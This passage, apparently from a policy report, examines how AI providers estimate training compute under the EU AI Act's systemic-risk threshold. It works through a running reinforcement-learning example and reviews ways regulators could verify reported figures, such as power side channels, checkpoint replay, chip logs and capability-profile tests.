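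An inspector also can't always use the energy figure to confirm the compute total, because the provider may have estimated the energy from that total. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that providers can do this when they don't know how much energy the training used.

### Estimating compute from the model

The European Commission lets providers use any reasonably accurate method to estimate compute, and describes two. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a large model that uses all its parameters for every token, this gives the first rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. The inspector needs the model configuration and the token counts, and can work out the compute for each stage separately.

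The configuration matters because training doesn't always take 6 operations per weight per token. Erben and colleagues point out that a weight takes only 4 if the developer freezes it, leaving it unchanged while training others. If the developer in the running example had frozen the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, as in LoRA, the updates would have taken about 0.8×10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2×10^24.

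Long passages can cause a larger error. In the usual design, a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the factor of 6 doesn't include this computation. The European Commission treats the omission as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the passage length in tokens. Almost every case meets that condition, since a model with 100 billion parameters would meet it even for passages of 100 billion tokens.

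This looks like a drafting mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites compares passage length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. If the layers are 10,000 numbers wide, the simple formula omits as much computation as it counts once a passage reaches about 120,000 tokens. Some programming models now write attempts longer than this, so the formula could miss a large part of the computation in their reinforcement learning, unless they use a way of comparing tokens that takes less computation. The running example ignores this extra computation.

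### Estimating compute from the chips

The hardware-based method uses chip time:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%, which would give between 2.6×10^23 and 7.9×10^23 FLOP.

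Utilisation is also easy to misread, because in monitoring software the word often means the share of time a chip is doing anything. That share can be close to 100% while the chip performs only a fifth of the operations it could.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations in both formats equally. The records therefore need to include the format each job used.

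Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process. Suppose each chip processes 659 tokens a second while updating the weights of the model in the running example. At 6×10^11 operations per token, it performs 3.95×10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak of 989 trillion. If the provider puts this 40% into the hardware formula, both the hardware and architecture formulas depend on the same token count. Their results have to match, so the match is no evidence that the count is right.

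### The running example in chip-hours

Suppose the developer does its reinforcement learning on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The model writes an attempt one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while weights load from memory. When the chips update the weights, they can process many tokens at once. So suppose they reach 20% utilisation when generating and 40% when updating.

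| Stage | FLOP | Utilisation | FLOP per chip per second | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 1.0×10^24 | 20% | 1.98×10^14 | 1.40 million |
| Updating the weights | 1.2×10^24 | 40% | 3.96×10^14 | 0.84 million |

An inspector who has the chip-hours and both utilisation figures can reverse the calculation:

1.40 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.20 = 1.0×10^24 FLOP

0.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 1.2×10^24 FLOP

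Together these give 2.2×10^24, and adding the original 8.4×10^24 gives 1.06×10^25. But if the log contains only one job of 2.24 million chip-hours, the inspector has to choose a single utilisation for all of it.

| Utilisation the inspector applies | Added compute | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for generating, 40% for updating | 2.2×10^24 | 1.06×10^25 |
| 40% for all hours | 3.2×10^24 | 1.16×10^25 |
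| 20% for all hours | 1.6×10^24 | 1.00×10^25 |

At 20%, the total equals the threshold and so doesn't exceed it. The true average is about 27.5%, which puts the total over the threshold, but the inspector could not calculate that average from the chip-hours without knowing how the job divided its time.

For reinforcement learning, token counts seem the better basis for a total, provided the developer logged every attempt. Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's methods, but they acknowledge that it can't distinguish between techniques run on the same chips. This is a serious drawback under the EU rules, which don't count some activities, such as evaluations and reward-model training.

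Across 23 models with enough published information for both methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 (±0.68). Erben and colleagues suggest using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the lower figure. If the architecture method correctly gave 1.06×10^25 for the running example and the hardware method gave a figure 1.4 times lower, the harmonic mean would be 8.8×10^24, which would wrongly put the model below the threshold.

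### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider also has to document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure and not of the true one, the lowest acceptable estimate for the running example is:

1.06×10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 8.2×10^24 FLOP

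The highest figure is 1.06×10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.5×10^25. An honest provider could therefore report 8.2×10^24, which is less than the model's true total before reinforcement learning began.

The margin doesn't change the threshold. A provider that has counted its tokens properly and knows that the total is 1.06×10^25 can't avoid notifying the Commission by choosing a rougher method. But a provider with poor records may honestly believe that its model is still below the threshold.

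| Honest estimate | What it implies about the true total |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7×10^24 | Below the threshold |
| 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 | Could be on either side |
| Above 1.43×10^25 | Above the threshold |

This is good enough for many models. A model with an estimated 10^24 FLOP stays far below the threshold after any ordinary fine-tune, and one with an estimated 5×10^25 is above it regardless of the details. The model in the running example was in the uncertain range from the start. If its release figure of 8.4×10^24 had been an estimate with the full 30% error, its true total could already have been 1.09×10^25.

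The Commission allows the margin partly because providers may have to make their estimates before training is complete. That reason no longer applies once the run is over and the records are complete, so it would be reasonable to ask for a more precise figure from any provider whose estimate falls in the uncertain range.

### Training without separate runs

The calculations so far assume that training has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that some providers may move to continuous training, in which a model keeps receiving updates and its compute grows gradually. Cursor already comes close to this by updating a model several times a day. The total is still well defined, but there is no final run to wait for before calculating it and no single plan to predict it from.

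A provider can deal with this by adding each day's compute to a running total. Suppose the developer in the running example runs its reinforcement learning on 1,000 chips, which would take about 93 days, with the same mix of generating and updating each day. The model would cross the threshold around day 68.

An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation throughout would calculate that the total crossed the threshold on day 47, while one who assumed 20% would place the crossing at the very end. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, so an error in utilisation can easily change whether it appears to have met the deadline.

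As with a planned run, the two weeks can start before the total crosses the threshold, once the provider can foresee that it will. In this example, the developer adds about 2.4×10^22 FLOP a day, so it could predict the date weeks ahead by dividing the remaining compute by the daily amount. If the daily amount varies, the prediction is less certain and the start of the two weeks is harder to establish.

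Training on customers' conversations creates another difficulty, because the same tokens are used both to answer the customer and to train the model. In the running example, if all of the 2×10^23 FLOP a day used to answer users counted as generating training data, it would use up the remaining 1.6×10^24 FLOP in eight days. If none of it counted, only the training updates would bring the model closer to the threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't address this case. Whatever the answer, the provider would need a log of which conversations it used for training, since the total number of tokens served doesn't show this.

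### Jobs that share chips

A company's overall invoices are a poor record of its training because answering users also takes a lot of chip time. At 20% utilisation on the same chips, serving a trillion tokens a day takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Eight days of serving use as much chip time as all the reinforcement learning. On a 90-day invoice covering both, the reinforcement learning would make up only about 8% of the chip-hours, and the inspector would need the scheduler log to find it.

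Even the scheduler log may not be enough if a chip runs training and other work at the same time. According to Erben and colleagues, existing tools can't measure utilisation separately for two processes on the same chip. If the processes use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the smaller format, which is higher than its peak speed for the larger one. This may overestimate the total, but they prefer that to missing a risky model.

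In the running example, this could double the added compute to 4.4×10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.28×10^25 FLOP. Providers could avoid the problem by using separate chips for work that counts toward the total and work that doesn't, though moving data between the two sets of chips might slow training.

### When the original total is unknown

A company that further trains someone else's model may not know whether it exceeds the one-third criterion, even with perfect records of its own work, because the original provider may not have disclosed how much compute it used.

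The *Model Documentation Form* doesn't help much in checking total training compute. It gives the AI Office the compute and the size of the training data to two significant figures, and gives national authorities rougher versions. Companies that build on the model receive neither figure and learn only the range in which the number of parameters falls, such as 100 to 500 billion.

A company that has the weights can count the parameters, but it still has to guess the number of training tokens. Suppose it knows the model in the running example has 100 billion parameters and believes the developer trained it on 8 to 20 trillion tokens. The original compute would then be between 4.8×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is between 1.6×10^24 and 4.0×10^24 FLOP. The company's own 2.2×10^24 FLOP falls inside this range.

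The European Commission sets fixed limits for companies that can't estimate the original compute, but doesn't specify how precise an estimate must be. If the 30% margin applied here, this range would be too wide. The company would then have to know whether the original model was in the systemic-risk class to choose the right limit, but its range for the original compute also spans that threshold.

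### Missing logs

Providers can recover some missing figures from other records. If the scheduler log is gone, a cloud invoice may still show the chip-hours. If the token counts are gone, providers can multiply the number of updates, recorded by the step counter in the last checkpoint, by the number of tokens per update, listed in the configuration file.

Small gaps are normal in very large runs. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for every chip. After a failure, the training program goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats some steps. The chip-hours include the repeated work but the step counter does not, so the two methods give different totals, though the difference is usually small. During the training of Llama 3, failures about every three hours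 reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

Losing the log of generated samples is more serious, because discarded attempts leave no trace in the checkpoints. In the running example, an inspector could still find the 2 trillion tokens that the developer trained on, but not the other 3 trillion that the model wrote. Without those 3 trillion, the total doesn't exceed the threshold.

If the scheduler log lists generation as a separate job, its 1.40 million chip-hours at 20% utilisation imply about 5 trillion tokens, which accounts for the missing compute. Otherwise, recovering it would require the developer to have kept the attempts. At four bytes per token, all 5 trillion would take up about 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A count of the tokens in each batch would take almost no space.

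## How can an outsider check that the records are true?

The compute thresholds now in force rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a company had reported all its training. An outsider can already detect a total that is wrong by a factor of ten, and in laboratory tests an electrical sensor can detect within seconds that a chip has started training. But nobody has yet shown that any method would detect the running example, 2.24 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning, in a working data centre that is also doing a much larger amount of work for users.

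### Understated and undeclared training

A company can understate a training run or not report it at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, separates these problems because they require different evidence. To check a declared run, an inspector tests whether the recorded computation produced the model. To rule out undeclared training, the inspector has to account for all the company's other chip time, then look for chips the company hasn't mentioned.

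The developer in the running example could under-report its compute through dishonesty or poor records. If it declared the reinforcement learning but forgot the compute used to write attempts, it would report 9.6×10^24 FLOP. If it recorded the whole job as serving users, it would report 8.4×10^24. Both figures are below the EU threshold, but the true total of 1.06×10^25 is above it.

Most research on verification concerns treaties between rival states, which might go to great lengths to hide training. A regulator checking a company usually faces a weaker opponent and can demand more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre and count the chips doesn't need chips that report their own location.

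The table lists the main methods from easiest to most demanding. The readiness ratings are Ansari's, except the first, which follows Erben and colleagues.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Whom the inspector must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Whether the developer's figures agree | The developer | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' data | Who used how many chips, and for how long | The cloud company | Usable now |
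| Power and other physical signals | What kind of work the chips do, and roughly how much | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Usable now for rough detection; close for detecting AI training |
| Replaying parts of the run | Whether the declared steps lead to the saved weights | Whoever runs the computers for the replay | Needs research |
| On-chip logs | Which weights a chip held, or how many operations it performed | The chip's maker | Needs research |
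| Network taps | What data passed between chips | The tap's maker | Needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a declared computation is correct | The proof's designers | Needs research |

### Comparing estimates with one another

The easiest check is to compare the total training compute calculated from the model with the total calculated from the chips, using documents that many EU providers already have to keep. Estimates made honestly can differ by up to a factor of 2, according to Erben and colleagues, so only a much larger gap, such as the tenfold one mentioned earlier, is good evidence of a violation. If a smaller gap looks odd, the regulator can ask for the figures behind each estimate.

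Suppose the developer in the running example left the reinforcement learning out of its token counts but included it in its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chip-hours would give an estimate of 1.16×10^25 FLOP, and the token counts would give 8.4×10^24 FLOP. The first estimate is only 1.4 times the second, and an honest developer's records could easily differ by that much.

The regulator can make a third estimate from energy use. It divides the energy used for training by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then converts these to FLOP. If each chip draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the reinforcement learning uses 2.24 gigawatt-hours. The comparison is useful only if the energy figure comes from a meter, not from the compute total. The meter also has to measure training separately, because the developer uses about as much energy in eight days of serving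 users.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's figures with one another can't reliably expose fraud, because the provider supplies all of them. A regulator that suspects fraud needs a figure from someone other than the provider.

### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud company has its own record of the hours they use. Converting these hours into FLOP gives an upper bound on the customer's training compute, because some of the chips may have been serving users or standing idle.

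An upper bound is most useful for showing that a company stayed below the threshold. At release, the model in the running example was 1.6×10^24 FLOP below it. Even at the full speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, that much computation would take about 450,000 chip-hours. If the developer had used fewer chip-hours than that on all its work since the release, the model could not have crossed the threshold.

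The developer in the example uses far too many chips for this. Serving a trillion tokens a day occupies about 11,700 chips, and the reinforcement learning uses another 1,000 for 93 days. Over those 93 days, the two workloads use about 28 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 4×10^25 FLOP of training, 18 times the amount the developer actually did.

The bound would be much tighter, at 3.2×10^24 FLOP, if the developer had rented the 1,000 training chips under a separate contract. That would still be enough to take the model over the threshold, so the regulator would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

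Cloud companies could also try to identify AI training themselves. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised it from measurements such as power, network traffic and memory activity. They were 95% accurate across ten model designs, in tests where users were not trying to hide anything.

The EU would have trouble getting this data. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the regulator would need help from other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm its figures. This confirmation is weaker evidence when both companies belong to the same corporate group. A cloud company also sees only the work that a customer does on the cloud company's chips.

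Chips that a developer owns are harder to count. A regulator could require chip sellers to report large sales, or search for data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

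The 1,000 chips in the running example would draw only about 1 megawatt and perform about 10^18 operations a second. The reporting rule in the 2023 US executive order applied to clusters capable of 10^20, a hundred times more. Measures like these target the largest pre-training runs, but a slower job on fewer chips can push a model over a threshold if the model is already close to it.

### Telling training from serving

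An inspector who can get near the chips can use their power draw to learn what kind of work they are doing. When a chip updates a model's weights, it moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so its power briefly drops. A chip that is only answering users doesn't update weights, so it doesn't show this drop.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

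They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A lower-overhead approach uses the chip's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip down, whereas an earlier method based on a detailed profiling tool made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the counter-based method had an average accuracy of 98% but detected the hardest disguise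 only 43% of the time. An inspector also has to trust the company's software, which reports the readings.

Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. The system in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead uses recordings of the current a chip draws while doing its declared work, such as serving users or idling, and raises an alarm when the current looks different. In a day of recordings from one H200, it detected all 188 periods of training inserted among the inference, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

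The system needs a good recording of every declared activity. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. That error is obvious, but other flaws in the recordings made the system miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly run known training to test the alarm.

It is unclear how well any of this would work for the running example. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp recorded any reinforcement learning. Writing attempts during reinforcement learning takes 1.40 million of the example's 2.24 million chip-hours (63%), and on the chip it is the same operation as answering users.

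Even a perfect classifier would therefore label most of the reinforcement learning as inference. An inspector who counted only time labelled as training would miss the compute used to write attempts and conclude that the model was below the threshold. But if the developer had declared no training, 840,000 chip-hours of weight updates would be ample reason to investigate.

Putting a sensor on every chip would also be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same cycle. In simulations, a method that looked for this pattern detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of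 readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

The most effective disguise of the rhythm escaped detection in 13% of simulated runs after a full day, but in a small-scale experiment it took 93% more compute to train the model equally well.

In these simulations, a single training run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power. The reinforcement learning in the running example occupies about 8% of the developer's chips, and the simulations treated jobs of that size as background. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that permitted fine-tuning and large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, and that the rhythm doesn't show how much compute a run uses.

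### Measuring the amount of compute

A regulator that enforces a threshold needs to know how many operations were performed, which means estimating them from electricity use. Experiments in 2026 tried this on two small machines, one of them a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia. A formula calibrated on 14 mock training jobs estimated the operations in 7 others from power and memory activity. The average error was 4.5% over 200 random splits of the jobs into these two groups.

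The other machine had two V100s, an older Nvidia chip once used to train leading models. Across 88 mock training jobs, the median error was 15.1% when the formula used power, memory activity and traffic between the chips. It was 12.9% with power alone, and a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. For jobs designed to distort the estimate, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

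Errors of this size would often be acceptable, because they affect only the added compute. The model in the running example took 8.4×10^24 FLOP before release. If the inspector knows that figure and measures the reinforcement learning compute 25% too low, the total is 1.005×10^25 FLOP, still just above the threshold. If the measurement is 41% too low, the total is 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

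But results from two V100s may not hold for 1,000 newer chips that train for three months next to 11,700 others. The mock jobs all imitated pre-training and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. When a model writes attempts, its chips spend much of the time waiting for memory and use more energy per operation, so a formula calibrated on pre-training would probably overestimate the compute. The readings also came from sensors inside the machines, which a suspicious inspector would not want to rely on.

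The company may also be running undeclared work on the same chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a chip could do before its energy use became too high for the declared work to explain. The answer depends on how much energy each operation takes. On Nvidia's A100, this ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of differences in number format. Even with the format fixed, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

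The limit is:

undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) / lowest energy per undeclared operation

Suppose an A100 spends 42% of its capacity on declared work, or 1.31×10^14 operations a second. An uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation amounts to 143 watts, and the uncertainty in idle power adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, these 184 watts are enough for another 3.6×10^14 operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's whole capacity for declared work. The ratio can be above 1 because the chip works faster in some number formats than in others.

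A power meter alone therefore sets only a weak limit. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.059 of the computation possible at full speed, but they assumed that the inspector could also rerun the declared work and that the operator accepted further restrictions. Even this limit might not be low enough for the running example. At full speed, the 11,700 chips that serve users could perform 9.3×10^25 FLOP in 93 days. If the same limit applied to them, they could do 5.5×10^24 FLOP of undeclared work, two and a half times as much as the reinforcement learning.

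### Repeating parts of the run

An inspector can test a training record directly by repeating some of the computation. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training and notes which data it used between them. The inspector later picks an interval at random, loads the checkpoint saved at its start, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The same procedure can confirm which data the developer used, a use researchers call proof of training data.

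Suppose the developer in the running example saved a checkpoint after every 100 of its 100,000 update steps, giving 1,000 intervals. Repeating 30 of them would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or 3% of the time spent on updates. If a tenth of all the intervals were false, the chance that 30 picked at random would all be genuine is about 0.9^30, or 4%. The developer would have to keep all the checkpoints, though, and at a terabyte each they would fill a petabyte.

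A matching replay is good evidence that the developer declared all the updates in that interval, because undeclared updates would normally have produced different weights. If the checkpoints run from the released weights to the new ones without a gap, the inspector can calculate the total compute used for the updates.

An inspector who repeated only the updates would still miss the discarded attempts. To find those, the inspector would have to have the model attempt the problems again. If the developer's selection rule kept about 40% of the generated tokens at several checkpoints, the inspector could infer that the 2 trillion training tokens came from about 5 trillion generated ones.

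Repeating 3% of the reinforcement learning in this way would take about 67,000 chip-hours. Replay seems the most promising way to check a declared run like the one in the example, but it still needs testing on a real run. A replay rarely matches the original exactly, because chips and software round numbers slightly differently. The inspector has to allow for some difference, which is harder for written attempts than for updates, since a single different token can change everything that follows. Baker and colleagues also list reliably recognising misleading code and data as an unsolved problem.

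The replay also gives the inspector's computers access to the weights, data and code, which are some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think a data centre trusted by both of two rival states would be "a tall order". A regulator and a company might find it easier to agree, for example to run the replay on the developer's premises under supervision.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

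Replaying declared training doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, which addresses this. The data centre keeps a register of each chip's work, and the inspector verifies a sample of the entries. The inspector then adds up the unexplained hours and checks whether they would be enough to break the rule.

In the running example, the developer used about 28 million chip-hours during the 93 days. Training with the same mix of generating and updating would take the model over the threshold in 1.63 million chip-hours, so the inspector would have to account for more than 94% of the total to rule it out. To rule out training at the chips' full speed, which would take fewer hours, the inspector would have to account for more than 98%.

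Most of those hours went into serving users, which the inspector would also have to verify. One possible check is to compare the number of tokens billed to customers with the total the chips generated, if the inspector could measure that total. Users receive a trillion tokens a day and the reinforcement learning generates about 54 billion more, so the total would be about 5% higher than the billed number. The developer's evaluations and its employees' own use of the model could also explain a difference of that size, so the inspector would have to verify those too.

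### Logs, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs

Accounting would be more reliable if the hardware kept its own records. Ansari describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which a chip occasionally computes a hash of the weights in its memory and stores it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors later examine a sample of the chips, and the developer has to produce a training record that matches the hashes. Since the hashes are made during training, the developer can't easily rewrite the record afterwards.

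Such logs could solve the main difficulty in the running example. A chip that serves users normally holds the same weights for weeks, but a chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning repeatedly receives new weights as the model improves. Its log would contain a series of different hashes, which would show that the generation was part of training. The distinction would be less clear for a company like Cursor, which updates its customers' model several times a day.

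Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist manipulation. Ansari describes putting 10,000 small security circuits on each chip instead, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A simple count would also include operations used to serve users, so the inspector would still need a log to separate those from training.

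Some existing chips can run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement about what they ran. In April 2026, Ansari reported that this did not yet work for jobs spread over many AI chips, and the reinforcement learning in the running example uses 1,000 of them.

A network tap is a separate device that records the data passing between chips. An inspector can add some versions to existing data centres, which avoids the wait for new chips. The tap can also send out hashes of the traffic as it records. If the developer later has to hand over the traffic itself, the inspector can check it against the hashes and then compare it with the declared work.

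Network traffic may distinguish reinforcement learning from serving better than power does. In the running example, a chip that serves users generates about 1,000 tokens a second, which is only a few kilobytes of text. Chips that generate attempts for training need new copies of the weights, and each copy is 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Scher and Thiergart propose using a similar difference to prevent training, by limiting the connection between a group of chips and the outside so that the group could serve text to users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

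Reading the traffic of a whole cluster is harder. Baker and colleagues list verifying that a cluster ran only the declared work from recordings of its traffic as an open problem. The most secure taps would also require new designs for the hardware around the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on device in less than two years, but in 2026 Ansari still rated such devices as needing research.

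A zero-knowledge proof would protect the developer's secrets better than a tap or a replay. It proves mathematically that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data involved. A developer could in principle prove that a certain series of updates turned the old weights into the new ones, without showing anyone the weights. But producing the proof takes extra computation, and Ansari reports that Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. Even if a proof took no more computation than the training itself, it would add 2.24 million chip-hours in the running example.

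The proof would also cover only the work that the developer declared. It could show that the updates took 1.2×10^24 FLOP and that the model wrote certain attempts, but not that there were no other updates or attempts. To check for those, the inspector would still need meters, taps or logs that covered the rest of the developer's chips.

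## Would a test of changed behaviour be a better rule than a count of compute?

Unlike a compute count, a behavioural test could catch a fine-tune that uses little compute but makes a model much more capable. It would also ignore training that uses a lot of compute but achieves little. But nobody can run the test until the training is done, and the result depends on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities and on where the cut-off is set, which nobody has agreed on. For now, such a test looks more useful as a supplement to the compute threshold than as a replacement.

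The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model already depends on behaviour in principle, because the one-third criterion is only a proxy for how much the model has changed.

### Measuring how far a model has changed

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change directly. The study is one of six that the Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained from outside experts, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

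The method they prefer compares the model's capability profile before and after the modification. The profile covers attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, explain how to measure these abilities with over 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model first rates how much of each ability every question demands. The tested model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability.

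The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences between their levels, ignoring direction. Suppose the model in the running example had levels of 3.6, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.5 at release, and 3.7, 3.8, 3.8 and 3.7 after its reinforcement learning. The distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the regulator had set a cut-off of 1, it would still count as the same model.

Small changes in the same direction add up under this measure. If three companies modify a model in succession and each raises its profile by 0.4, the final model is 1.2 away from the original. A regulator that compared it with the original would count it as a new model, whereas the EU's compute rule provides no way to add up modifications by different companies.

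Losses count as much as gains, so a company that made a model worse by compressing it could also end up with a new model. Better prompts and added tools wouldn't count, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two versions' answers question by question. For this they suggest a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement by chance:

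CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 70% of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that score would both be right on 49% of the questions and would happen to pick the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If the two versions agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.79. If they agree on 60%, it is 0.17. The capability profile could be unchanged in both cases, because it depends on how many questions of each difficulty the model gets right, not which ones.

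A regulator would have to compare the original model with itself before setting a cut-off for CAPA. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that a model gives each option, so an unsure model can score low even against an exact copy of itself. For example, a model that always gave 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of the three wrong ones would score 0.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because they reflect broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark. But a profile can miss narrow changes that matter for safety. For example, fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing to help with weapons might barely change any of the four levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, but leave this for future work. Another of the six studies, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks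 in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Where would the cut-off go?

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no cut-off, which they regard as a policy choice, and they report no trial of their method on modified models. The scores that Burden and colleagues give for 15 models give some idea of the scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o averages 3.90 across the abilities and o1 averages 5.33, a difference of 1.43. With four abilities, the distance between the two models is at least 4 × 1.43, or about 5.7, although the extra training behind o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

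Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73. If GPT-4o is ahead of it in every ability, the distance between the two models is only about 0.7. Models trained separately by different companies can therefore be closer in behaviour than a model and its successor. The distance measures only how much behaviour differs, so a regulator would still need other evidence of which model came from which.

Burden and colleagues use the same scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. Eight of the 15 models qualify with a required average of 3.5, four with 4.0, and only o1 with 4.5. They say that 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o's average falls just short of it. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, also falls just short,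 while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes.

Running thousands of questions after every modification would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data that went into the change. They think a regulator would first have to test how well these predict changes in behaviour. It would apply one modification method, such as LoRA, in varying amounts to several models and measure how much each model's profile changed. If the amount predicted the change well enough, the regulator could convert its behavioural cut-off into a limit on compute or data. Each method would need its own limit, because some change behaviour much more than others with the same compute. The one-third criterion is a proxy of this kind, but it applies the same fraction to every method.

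### A test for the most advanced capabilities

A model can change a great deal without becoming dangerous, so a model that counts as new doesn't necessarily belong in the systemic-risk class. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses a single score to assess whether a model belongs in that class. To calculate it, a tester writes the model's result on each of four benchmarks as a fraction, multiplies each fraction by the benchmark's weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25.

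| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

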